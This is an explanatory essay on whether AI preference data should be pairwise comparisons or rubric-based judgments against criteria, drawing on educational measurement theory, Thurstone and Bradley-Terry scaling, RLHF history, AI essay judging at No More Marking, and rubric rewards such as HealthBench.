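# Should AI preference data be relative comparisons or judgments against criteria?

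## Preference data and the two ways of reading a score

Preference data are recorded judgments, made by people or AI models, of how good an AI system's answers are. Developers use them to train or test systems. Many researchers use the term only for judgments that one answer beats another, but verdicts on single answers serve the same purposes, so the definition here includes both. A judge can compare two answers to the same prompt or check a single answer against stated requirements. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys judge the same legal work both ways, and they observe that people who build tests of AI systems rarely justify their choice of method.

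Researchers in educational measurement, the study of how to turn students' work into scores, have argued for decades over whether to grade students against one another or against a standard. AI developers face a choice that looks similar, and AI researchers have taken both the rubric and the method of comparison from that field. The two choices overlap a good deal but are not the same, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

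### One prompt, two labels

Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a seven-year-old, in fifty words or fewer, why the sky is blue. Answer A reads: "Sunlight is many colors mixed together. When it hits the air, the molecules scatter blue light much more than red, so blue reaches your eyes from every part of the sky." Answer B reads: "The sky is like a giant mirror! It looks down at the big blue sea all day long and copies its color."

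One way to label this pair is with a comparison, which is a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better, or that they tie. Here the judge reads both answers and records only that A is better. Someone who sees just the label can't tell whether A is any good.

The other way is to use a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, that yields a score for one answer. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for the right cause (air scatters blue light more than red), 3 for using only words that a seven-year-old knows, and 2 for staying within fifty words. The judge scores A alone and gives it 7 out of 10, withholding the vocabulary points because of "molecules". B, also scored alone, gets 5 because it is short and uses easy words but gives the wrong cause. Each yes-or-no ruling is a criterion judgment, a judgment of one answer alone against a stated requirement or a described level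 of quality. AI researchers commonly have a judge model make the rulings and then divide the points earned by the points available, as in the scheme in *ExecRubrics* (2026).

Both labels put A ahead, but the rubric also shows that A's weakness is its vocabulary and B's is its science. A would still score 7 points if B had never been written. But the rubric has no item for charm, while a judge comparing the two answers can give B some credit for its vivid picture of a mirror, even without having planned to. The two-point gap also depends partly on the weights the rubric's author chose. If the weights on cause and vocabulary were swapped, B would win 7 to 5.

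### From the label to the model

Developers use comparisons to train a model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first use a large set of comparisons to train a separate reward model, which learns to give higher numerical scores to the kinds of answers that judges preferred. The policy, meaning the AI model in training, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model, by raising its probability of writing the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

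Rubrics came into training later. A judge checks each of the policy's new answers against the rubric's items, and the resulting score is the reward. Yang and colleagues describe comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no program can check an answer for correctness. Developers can also turn rubric scores into comparisons by scoring several answers and pairing a high scorer with a low one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists this general kind of preference optimization among the uses of rubrics, along with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected answers. If the two sky answers went into ordinary DPO this way, "7 against 5" would become "A over B", and the size of the gap would be lost.

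Testers collect the same kinds of label over many prompts, but they summarize the labels instead of using them to update the model. BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks from the company Harvey, has a separate rubric for each task that awards points for substance, structure and style and deducts points for faults such as hallucinations. GDPval, which covers professional tasks in many fields including law, relies on comparisons.

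### Glaser's distinction

The educational vocabulary comes from Robert Glaser, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, and mainly from a short article he published in 1963. W. James Popham, who helped spread the idea, tells the story in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), a retrospective for ASCD, an association of educators. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each trainee's score by comparing it with those of earlier trainees. This suited the military, which wanted the best applicants for a limited number of places. Glaser later took up programmed instruction, in which students work through small steps with immediate feedback and the designers revise the material until nearly everybody learns it. When it worked, almost every student scored near the top. Comparing these scores gave teachers no useful information, even though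 the students had plainly learned a great deal.

A norm-referenced score gives a performer's position relative to other performers, the norm group. A criterion-referenced score describes what the performer can do or which standard the performer met. Glaser's account of criterion-referenced scores, which Glass (1976) quotes at length in *Standards and Criteria*, starts from a continuum that runs from no proficiency to perfect performance, with specific behaviors defining the points along it. A student's score is one of these points, so it conveys a degree of competence that is "independent of reference to the performance of others". Six years after Glaser's account, Popham and T. R. Husek brought the idea to a wide audience with a paper that defined criterion-referenced measures as those that establish "an individual's status with respect to some criterion, i.e., performance standard".

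Popham illustrates the two ways of reading a score with a spelling test. A class spends the year on 250 hard words, and the final test is a representative sample of them. If a student spells 90 percent of the sample correctly, one reading is that the student has mastered about 90 percent of the 250 words. The other reading is the student's percentile in the norm group, which could be the 30th, 78th or 98th for the same score, depending entirely on how well the others spelled.

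For this reason Popham insists that only interpretations of scores, not tests themselves, can be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced. He imagines a school district that builds a test to find out which of three mathematical skills each student has mastered, and some years later draws up tables to compare students with earlier test takers. The unchanged test now supports both readings. This distinction also resolves an old confusion. *Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972), a paper for a meeting of American measurement specialists, noted that definitions already differed so much that a single test could count as norm-referenced under one and criterion-referenced under another.

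### The criterion is not the pass mark

Glaser borrowed the word "criterion" in "criterion-referenced" from older psychometrics, where it meant the real-world behavior that a test was supposed to predict. For a questionnaire about vocational interests, the criterion was the occupations that people actually went into. Glaser told Glass in 1976 that he had meant the word in this sense and had in mind tests tied closely to the behavior itself. People who meet the term often take the criterion to be the passing score instead, and Glass traced how this happened.

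Around the same time, in 1962, Robert Mager published a popular guide to writing instructional objectives. In it, he told teachers to set a minimum acceptable performance for each objective, such as solving at least seven linear equations in thirty minutes. Glass held that Popham mixed the two ideas, and the phrase "i.e., performance standard" in the 1969 definition supports his view. By 1976, four of the five papers at a symposium on criterion-referenced testing were essentially about the mathematics of cut-off scores.

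In his later account, Popham grants that he and Husek failed to take a clear stance, but he disputes Glass's reading of Glaser's 1963 article. Glass found a single lapse into talk of minimum levels, whereas Popham finds Glaser using "criterion" in both senses, for a level of performance and for a domain of skill or knowledge. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, similarly found two ideas in Glaser, absolute standards and a behavioral description of what a test covers, and attributed the later disagreements to the different weight people gave each. Glass and the later Popham nevertheless agree that the criterion is the described domain, and that a pass mark is a separate, optional decision. According to Popham, most measurement specialists had accepted this view by the end of the 1970s, though in 2014 he complained that the view of a criterion as a level of performance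 was gradually returning.

The sky rubric fits this reading. A score of "7 out of 10" is criterion-referenced even though no one has decided whether 7 is enough, because anyone can look up which requirements A met. If a developer then requires an 8, A fails, but it still meets the same requirements.

The educators' remedy leaves one problem unsolved. AI rubrics often consist of binary items, and each binary item has its own pass mark. An answer might fail the vocabulary item for using one word like "molecules", or only for using three. Whoever writes the item has to decide where that threshold lies as well as what the item covers. Otherwise the judge will decide, perhaps differently from one answer to the next.

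### Four choices that come bundled

"Comparisons or rubrics?" sounds like one question. It contains at least four, and a developer can answer each of them without settling the others.

A developer has to decide how many answers the judge sees at once. In *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales*, No More Marking, a British company that runs school writing assessments by comparative judgement (building a scale of work from many comparisons), contrasts two questions judges can ask, "which piece is better?" and "what is this piece worth?" A judge who sees two pieces can still answer the second question about each. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) covers three arrangements: annotators mark the errors in one translation, mark the errors in two translations side by side, or rank the two. Side-by-side marking produces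 a list of errors for each translation, which converts into a score for each.

Glaser asked whether a score compares a performer with other performers or with a standard. Someone usually decides this after the judging, when the labels are turned into a number that other people will read.

The judge can also evaluate quality as a whole or in parts. In a holistic judgment, the judge assesses overall quality without building it up from separate criteria. Chen and colleagues arrange rubrics by how finely they divide quality: a holistic rubric gives a single overall verdict, an analytic one scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic one uses yes-or-no items like the three about the sky. They regard the holistic kind more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a full example of one. Both holistic and itemized judgments can be made about one answer or two. A judge who gives an answer "7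 out of 10, overall" is judging a single answer holistically. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for an itemized comparison, in which a judge model is shown two answers and a list of binary rubric items and asked which answer better satisfies the list.

*MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, tested every combination of these choices. Judge models saw either one answer or two, with or without written five-point guidelines. The guidelines raised the judges' accuracy at picking the preferred answer by 2.5 percent on average when they saw one answer at a time, and by roughly 1 percent when they saw two. So the choices are separable, but they interact, because a second answer already supplies some of the grounding that a guideline would.

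The last choice is whether a label records only which answer is better or also by how much. "A is better" gives only the order, "A is much better" adds a rough size, and scores of 7 and 5 give the size in points, though what a point is worth may be unclear. Later processing can convert either kind of label into the other. Given enough comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into scores, recovers distances from order alone. *Pair2Score* (2026) goes from order to scores by first training a model to compare essays, then converting it into one that scores each essay separately on traits. *ExecRubrics* goes from scores to order, counting a rubric as effective when it gives the preferred answer the higher score, regardless of the size of the gap.

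The table sets out six practices by these four choices.

| Practice | Answers in view | What the score refers to | Whole or parts | Order or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two answers | Two | The other answer | Whole | Order |
| Scoring one answer with a three-item rubric | One | Stated requirements | Parts | Size, in points |
| Picking the answer that better meets a list of items | Two | The other answer | Parts | Order |
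| Marking errors in two translations side by side | Two | Listed kinds of error | Parts | Size |
| Comparing an essay with anchor scripts of described quality | Two | Described levels of writing | Whole | Size, once the anchors have places on a scale |
| Marking a test individually and reporting percentiles | One | Other test takers | Parts | Order |

### Where the usual equation breaks

The last two rows of the table matter most because they contradict the usual assumption that comparisons are norm-referenced and rubrics are criterion-referenced.

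An anchor is a fixed answer or system of known quality that judges see repeatedly to keep a scale consistent. Australian researchers have developed a way to mark school writing using anchors. Teachers first compare many pairs of student scripts, until each script has a place on a common scale. The researchers keep a well-spaced set of these scripts as anchors. Teachers then place a new essay on the scale by deciding which anchor it most resembles. Humphry and Heldsinger (2020), in *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing*, report high agreement among classroom teachers who marked primary pupils' stories this way.

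Every judgment in the procedure is relative, but the result can still be criterion-referenced. This works only if somebody describes what writing at each anchor is like, or matches the anchors to written descriptions of the grades from A to E. A parent can then learn from "on a level with the C script" what the child can do, and that result would remain true if every classmate wrote a better essay the next day.

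Many tests of AI systems use an anchor without describing what it can do. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines tests in which a judge model compares every system's answers with those of one chosen system, the anchor. If a new system wins 60 percent of the time, its developers know where it stands relative to the anchor. The win rate is a norm-referenced score with a norm group of one, unless someone has separately worked out what the anchor can and cannot do.

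The same comparisons can also support both readings. No More Marking offers schools results from its comparison scale as both national grades and writing ages, according to its product page, *Innovative Assessment for Schools*. A grade places a pupil's work against a national standard, while a writing age gives the age at which such work is typical.

In the percentile row, an examiner marks each paper alone against a key. The office then converts the marks into percentiles, so the report no longer shows how well each candidate knew the subject. Testers of AI systems do something equivalent when they score each system with a rubric but publish only the ranking. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also turn scores into comparisons during training. They sample several answers to a prompt and reward each one by how far its score is above the group's average, so an answer that meets every rubric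 item earns nothing extra if all the others do too.

Treating comparisons as norm-referenced and rubrics as criterion-referenced works well for a single label as the judge gives it. "A is better" describes A's position relative to B, while "A gives the right cause" describes whether A meets a requirement. This classification is also a reasonable guess about a published score when nobody explains how it was produced, since most people who collect comparisons never describe their anchors. It fails as a definition because the number of answers the judge sees does not determine what the final score refers to.

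Rubrics also have weaknesses. Some are partly comparative. Chen and colleagues describe criteria meant to bring out the differences between candidate answers, and someone who writes such criteria by looking at A and B is basing the standard on the norm group. A rubric score also describes only one answer. To say what a system can do, a tester needs prompts that fairly represent a described domain, as the sampled words represented the 250 in Popham's spelling test. A high average over a haphazard collection of prompts doesn't show what the system can do across a domain, however carefully the judges applied each item.

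It is also much easier to get a norm-referenced result from rubric scores than to get a criterion-referenced result from comparisons. Sorting several systems by their rubric scores is enough to rank them, but collecting more comparisons can't establish whether any of them meets a criterion. Ten thousand comparisons among ten poor systems will rank them very precisely, but finding out that they are poor requires a separate description of good work.

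## The case for comparing answers

Defenders of comparisons argue that judges can't reliably provide the information an absolute score is supposed to give. A mark out of ten depends heavily on who gives it. A choice between two pieces of work, they say, depends much less on the judge, and enough of these choices can be combined into a scale. Most defenders know that a ranking of ten poor systems won't show that all ten are poor. Louis Thurstone, the Chicago psychologist who worked out the method in the 1920s, stated openly that the zero point of his scale was arbitrary.

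### Thurstone's scale

Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different days will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) attributes this to variation in how good each sample seems to the person looking at it. The impression is usually close to a typical value for that sample, but occasionally well above or below it. Thurstone defined his scale so that these impressions form a bell curve around each sample's typical value. The distance between two samples is the distance between the centers of their curves.

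This inconsistency makes measurement possible, because a judge who never wavered would reveal only the order of the samples and not the distances between them. When two samples are far apart, their curves hardly overlap and the judge nearly always picks the better one, but when they are close, the judge wavers. The share of judgments that a sample wins therefore shows how far ahead it is. The simplest of the five versions of Thurstone's law assumes that impressions of every sample fluctuate equally. Under that assumption, a sample that wins 80 percent of the time lies about 1.2 units above its rival, where one unit is the standard deviation of the impressions that a single sample makes.

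Thurstone called the scale an artificial construct and didn't assume it matched anything physical. He later described its unit as "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*. But he thought experiments could show such a scale to be wrong, because distances calculated from some comparisons should agree with those calculated from others.

### From wins to scores

Most people who build scales from comparisons today use a close relative of Thurstone's formula. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and it replaces the bell curve with a similar curve that makes the arithmetic easier. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, use the same formula under the name of the Rasch model. In words, the difference in quality between A and B equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge will prefer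 A. If a and b are the two scores, then:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose answer A beats answer B in 8 of 10 judgments. The odds are 8 to 2, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. If B beats answer C in 7 of 10, the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the logarithm is 0.85. These logarithms are the gaps between the answers' scores. Only the gaps matter, so C can have a score of 0. B then gets 0.85, and A, which is 1.39 higher, gets about 2.2.

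These scores predict how often A would beat C, even though no judge has compared them. Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so the odds that A beats C are 4 times 2.33, or about 9.3 to 1. A should therefore win about 90 percent of the time. Thurstone's bell curve gives 91 percent. Adding 100 to all three scores would leave every prediction unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

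### When the wins don't line up

Suppose that judges now do compare A with C, and A wins only 6 times in 10. No three scores can fit all the results exactly. A computer program has to look for the scores that fit best. It starts with a guess, works out how many wins each answer ought to have, checks these totals against the real ones, and adjusts the scores until the totals match. Here A has 14 wins in all, B has 9 and C has 7. The scores that reproduce these totals imply the following:

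| Pair | Share of judgments won | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 57% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |

With ten judgments per pair, misses of this size could be luck. But the model also can't represent preferences that run in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 7 to 3, every answer has ten wins and all three get the same score. The model then predicts an even split for each pair, although the judges had a clear favorite in each.

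This can happen even when each judge is consistent. One judge might care most about accuracy and rank the answers A, B, C. Another might care most about clarity and rank them B, C, A, while a third might want brevity and rank them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the work.

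Whitehouse and Pollitt count the model's fragility as an advantage, because if judges disagree about what is good, no scale emerges and the organizers find out. The organizers can also use the gaps between predicted and actual choices to identify particular judges whose choices fit the model badly, often while the judging is still going on. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had fifteen experienced examiners compare English essays and dropped one examiner's data because the choices fitted so badly.

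That reply works better for school essays than for AI. A poor fit doesn't show whether a judge is careless or has different but defensible taste, and an AI system's users can differ a good deal in taste. A rubric never produces circular rankings, because it gives every answer a score and scores can always be put in order. But it can do this only because whoever set the weights has already decided how much accuracy, clarity and brevity each count.

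### Strict and lenient markers

The best-known argument for comparisons is that judges don't need to share a scale. Suppose a lenient marker would give essay A a 9 and essay B an 8, while a strict marker would give them a 6 and a 5. Both think A is better, but if the strict marker scores only A and the lenient one scores only B, B gets the higher score, 8 to 6. Exam boards in England typically have one marker per essay, so a student's result can depend on which marker they get.

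Either marker would have picked A in a comparison. In *Let's stop marking exams* (2004), Pollitt, then a researcher at the Cambridge exam board, wrote that "the judge's standard cancels out". If a mark is the quality of the work plus the marker's leniency, subtracting one of a marker's marks from another removes the leniency. Thurstone had noticed that a judge's mood cancels out in the same way, because a judge who feels generous sees a little more merit in both samples.

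Pollitt doubted that written descriptions of each grade could give examiners the common scale they are meant to provide. He drew on the psychologist Donald Laming, who held that there is no such thing as an absolute judgment. An examiner who reads a description of C-grade work has to imagine some C-grade work and compare the script with that, and different examiners imagine different scripts. Pollitt suggested that examiners compare the script with a real one instead.

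No More Marking illustrates the point with a game in which players first try to identify eight shades of purple one at a time, then compare them. According to its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, most people get fewer than half right in the first task and all of them right in the second. A reader fairly objected under the post that teachers spend years learning what good writing looks like, while nobody trains that long to connect the number 4 with a shade of purple. The exam board AQA also has doubts, and its *Comparative Judgement* (2023) relays the complaint that the general claim about human judgment rests on little beyond the work of Thurstone and Laming.

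Differences in severity can also be corrected statistically. If both markers mark some of the same scripts, an analyst can see that one runs three points higher and subtract the three points. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* suggests that this correction and the number of judgments may explain much of comparative judgement's success, so the individual judgments need not be any better. The same approach extends to AI. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a statistical model that estimates how human and AI judges differ, whether they give scores or choose between two answers. The model can also adjust for factors such as answer length.

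Defenders of comparisons can reply that correcting for severity requires markers to grade some of the same work and each marker's severity to stay constant. A comparison cancels severity without anyone estimating it. But neither method cancels a difference in values. If one judge cares about scientific accuracy and another about simple vocabulary, they may choose different answers about the sky regardless of how lenient they are. Whitehouse and Pollitt accept this when they say the canceling depends on "a set of shared criteria".

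The argument is strongest when many people share the judging. If a single AI model scores every answer with the same prompt, no answer gets a stricter judge than another. The problem returns if the developer switches to another judge model halfway through.

### Quality that nobody wrote down

Pollitt also objected to the way exams add up marks. Exam boards split marking into many small decisions because examiners agree on those more readily than on one large one. Pollitt thought this led people who write questions to choose ones that hundreds of markers can mark alike, even if they would rather ask something else. He also saw no particular reason why a weighted sum of small judgments should equal the right overall judgment. He argued that if everyone wants an overall judgment, examiners should make it directly.

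This rests on the belief that experts can recognize quality they can't list. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* quotes Hamp-Lyons (1990) on qualities of a text "greater than the sum of the text's countable elements". The charm of sky answer B is a small example. Examiners presumably judged work as a whole before marking was introduced. In *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012), Pollitt points out that marking is little more than two centuries old and that universities adopted it mainly to cope with a rising number of graduates.

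One drawback of comparing answers is that the judge's choice comes without reasons. A mark scheme shows students and teachers what earns credit, and Whitehouse and Pollitt concede that holistic judgment does not. AQA adds that this leaves students with little basis for an appeal. Judges may also rely on a bad criterion without stating it. No More Marking reports that handwriting swayed its teachers in most of the large errors it has found.

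Organizers can supply some of the criteria and explanations that comparisons lack. In a study of 564 geography essays, Whitehouse and Pollitt gave judges two short statements of what matters in geography and let them type a brief comment after each choice. They discouraged longer comments because these would slow the judges down and make the choice less holistic. So there is a trade-off between explaining a judgment and keeping it intuitive. Comments also record what a judge was thinking about, which may not be what determined the choice.

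The missing reasons also cause a problem in AI training. A reward model trained only on which answer won needs many pairs to distinguish a preference for accuracy from one for length or a confident tone. If these traits usually occur together in the winning answers, the model may learn to reward the wrong one.

### Quick choices, but many of them

A single comparison takes little time. In Walland and Benton's study, examiners compared two essays in less than half the time it normally takes to mark one. But one comparison provides very little information, so each essay needs many. In that study, making enough comparisons for reliable results took longer in total than ordinary marking.

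A small selection of pairs is enough, because the model links essays that nobody has compared directly, as it did with A and C. Whitehouse and Pollitt's 564 essays could form 158,766 pairs, but their 23 judges made only 150 choices each, a total equal to about 2 percent of that number.

A comparison between two equally good scripts gives the most information because nobody can predict the result. Pollitt calculates that a comparison gives 64 percent as much information when one script has an 80 percent chance of winning, and only 36 percent as much when the chance is 90 percent. The system in the geography study therefore borrowed a rule from chess tournaments. After a random first round, it paired essays that had won equally often. Later it paired essays with similar estimated scores.

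### A scale without a top

A rubric has a maximum score, so it can't separate answers that reach it. If someone rewrites sky answer A without the word "molecules", it scores 10 out of 10, and so does every other answer that meets the same three requirements. A judge comparing two such answers can still prefer one of them. On a Bradley-Terry scale, an answer that beats A in 8 of 10 judgments scores 1.39 higher than A, and the scale has no maximum. No More Marking advertises scores without ceiling or floor effects.

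An open scale doesn't help judges tell two excellent answers apart, however. If they can't see which is better, their votes split evenly and both answers get the same score. The formula also can't settle on a score for an answer that wins every comparison, because a higher score always fits its record slightly better. Testers can deal with this by comparing it with a stronger answer, if one exists. They don't have to rewrite the standard, which is convenient when systems improve quickly.

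### Why AI developers chose comparisons

Early developers of preference-trained AI asked for comparisons for a practical reason. For their 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs to do things that are hard to define in a formula, such as a backflip. Few people could write down exactly what makes a good backflip, but almost anyone can see which of two attempts is better.

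People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one or called it a tie. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming a 10 percent chance that a person had chosen at random. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some settings and just as useful for learning. They also ran a test in which the simulator supplied perfect labels. In the robot tasks, reward models that learned from comparisons did much better than those that learned from the true scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. In Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. So even without human raters, comparisons had an advantage in some tasks.

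Five years later Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a language model in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced up to 36 comparisons per prompt. The resulting InstructGPT models became the pattern for later chat models. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

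This reward model's scores also had an arbitrary zero, so before using the model in training, the researchers shifted the scores to make the contractors' written answers average zero. Both teams' success shows that comparisons work well enough to train useful systems. Neither team tested comparisons against an itemized rubric, however, so their results don't show whether criteria would have worked better.

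### AI judges at No More Marking

No More Marking has since moved most of its judging from teachers to AI. It first asked language models to give each piece of writing a mark, but they made errors that the company found baffling. *AI in university assessment*, a Cambridge-led study from ai@cam, similarly found that AI marks fell in the right degree band only 35 to 63 percent of the time and bunched toward the middle.

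Comparisons also had problems at first. No More Marking's *Superintelligent judges* describes an early test in which the company asked a 2024 model to make 398 choices between children's stories. Swapping the order of the stories changed 23 percent of its choices. Human judges barely had this problem, having chosen the left-hand script in 51 percent of 37 million decisions. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* reported that in the company's first large trial, in 2025, the AI judged every pair twice to cancel the effect.

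No More Marking now lets schools choose how much of the judging to give to AI, and recommends 90 percent. At that level, each piece of writing appears in up to 18 comparisons by AI and two by teachers. A statistical model combines the results into one scale from about 300 to 700. The company had assessed nearly half a million pieces this way by February 2026, according to its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). It credits cheaper models more than smarter ones, because low prices let it judge each piece many times and average out the mistakes.

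The largest check No More Marking has described, in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, covers about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools. The AI agreed with 83 percent of 133,983 decisions by teachers. The company puts agreement between human judges at about 85 percent. Half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points (about two standard deviations).

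The 83 percent is the share of teachers' decisions that matched the final scores, not the share of pairs on which a teacher and an AI made the same choice. No More Marking explained to a reader that it first computes the final scores from all the judgments, human and AI, and then counts an agreement if the teacher chose the piece that ended up with the higher score. Each teacher's quick decision is therefore compared with the pooled result of about twenty judgments per piece, including the teacher's own. Pooling removes much of the random error from the AI's side, so a single AI judgment would probably agree with a single teacher less often.

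The figure also depends on how similar the pieces are. No More Marking's *An AI marking case study* describes a teacher who judged one class of 26 and agreed with the AI only 62 percent of the time. The company attributes this to the class's narrow range of ability, and the Bradley-Terry model does predict more disagreement when scores are close. But a low figure could equally come from a judge who values different things, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

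Other evidence compares overall scores rather than single decisions. In one assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds, nearly half the schools used AI judges and the rest used only teachers. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* gives an average score of 493 for both groups. The AI-judged scores were somewhat less spread out, with a standard deviation of 39 against 46, and the company isn't sure why. The schools chose their own method, so the pupils may have differed too.

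No More Marking says that every large disagreement it has reviewed turned out to be a human error. It acknowledges smaller AI errors, and says that in the earlier step of transcribing handwriting, the AI sometimes improves on what the child wrote. All of these figures are detailed and plausible, but they come from the company itself, which sells the service to schools and advertises more than 1,400 of them as users.

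No More Marking's *What do you prefer* answers worries about opaque AI judges with constant checking. Teachers keep making a tenth of the decisions, so the company would notice if the AI began to drift. But a reader pointed out under the post that pupils will want to challenge their overall score, and two human comparisons per piece are too few to work out what score teachers alone would have given.

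The AI judges also differ from the expert in Pollitt's argument, who recognizes quality without a list. No More Marking gives them criteria in the prompt and asks which piece is better in light of them, so even this comparison requires someone to write down what good writing is.

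## The case for judging each answer against criteria

If someone has to write down what good work is before the judging starts, a judge could check each answer against that description without comparing it to other answers. The British driving test works this way. The government publishes the standard, instructors teach it, and a candidate who fails can see which faults the examiner marked. A candidate can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but one serious fault means failure. If every learner reached the standard, all of them would pass.

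A judge who uses criteria can pass every answer, while a ranking always puts one last. This matters to a developer who wants all of a system's answers to be safe. If two answers are both dangerous, a judge with criteria can fail both, but a judge who compares them may well pick one, and training then makes the policy more likely to write answers like it.

Criteria also give reasons for a judgment, which comparisons lack. Shan and Shao (2026) write in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that rubrics give developers control over which qualities training rewards. A developer can read the items and reweight or remove the ones that cause trouble. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) note in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that comparisons are of limited use when a tester has only one answer or needs a finer scale than better and worse.

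### How a list becomes a score

Suppose a user asks what to do about a small burn from a hot pan. The rubric gives 5 points for advice to cool the burn under running water and 3 points for explaining when to see a doctor. It subtracts 4 points for advice to put butter on the burn. The model tells the user to hold the burn under cool water for twenty minutes and then cover it, and doesn't mention doctors or butter.

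Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a fault as one more thing to get right, so an answer that avoids it earns the points:

score = (5 + 0 + 4) / (5 + 3 + 4) = 9/12 = 0.75

In general, let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i. Let zᵢ be 1 if the answer meets the requirement or avoids the fault, and 0 if it doesn't. Then, ignoring the minus signs on the weights:

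score = Σ |wᵢ| zᵢ / Σ |wᵢ|

Another common formula subtracts points for each fault committed and divides by the positive points alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics in training, describes this as the standard choice, with any result below 0 raised to 0. The same answer about the burn then scores 5/8, or about 0.63. The two formulas compare as follows:

| Answer | Points for avoiding the fault | Points off for committing it |
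|---|---|---|
| Cool water only | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Cool water, when to see a doctor, and butter | 8/12 = 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that" | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0/8 = 0 |
| Butter only | 0/12 = 0 | −4/8, raised to 0 |

Both formulas put answers to the same prompt in the same order, except where the second formula cuts scores off at zero. There, a useless answer and a harmful one get the same score, so training has no reason to prefer the useless one. The first formula gives them different scores, but it also gives a refusal a third of the points. Anyone who averages scores over many prompts needs to know which formula produced them.

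### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests AI models on 5,000 conversations about health. For these conversations, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation. A smaller set, which required several physicians to agree, covers recurring matters such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. A model grades the answers against the criteria, and Arora and colleagues found that on this smaller set, its grades matched physicians' judgments about as well as physicians' judgments matched each other. OpenAI's o3 scored 60 percent at the time, and the older GPT-4o scored 32 percent.

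Few developers can hire 262 physicians, so most training rubrics come from models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The models worked from a reference answer to each prompt and labeled every item essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has one essential item for using the formula and another for recommending about 150. Less important items include showing the steps and explaining why the first dose is only partial.

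A judge can rule on each criterion separately or read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. Separate rulings aren't always better. Dev and colleagues tested both methods on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to make models misbehave, all of which people had already graded. Putting the whole rubric in a single request consistently did better than breaking it into weighted subcriteria.

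Some rubric items can be checked without relying on a judge's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract a value, such as a time or an option letter, from the answer, and an ordinary program to check it. The model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the answer. The program can then mark these items strictly right or wrong, but this works only when the correct value is known in advance.

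### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used their rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters. A judge model scored 16 of that model's answers to each prompt. They compared this with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method did up to 31 percent better on HealthBench, in relative terms, and 7 percent better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. In that method the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating, so the gain came from the criteria and not from adding up separate rulings.

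Some of the gain also came from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge worked with | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
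| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

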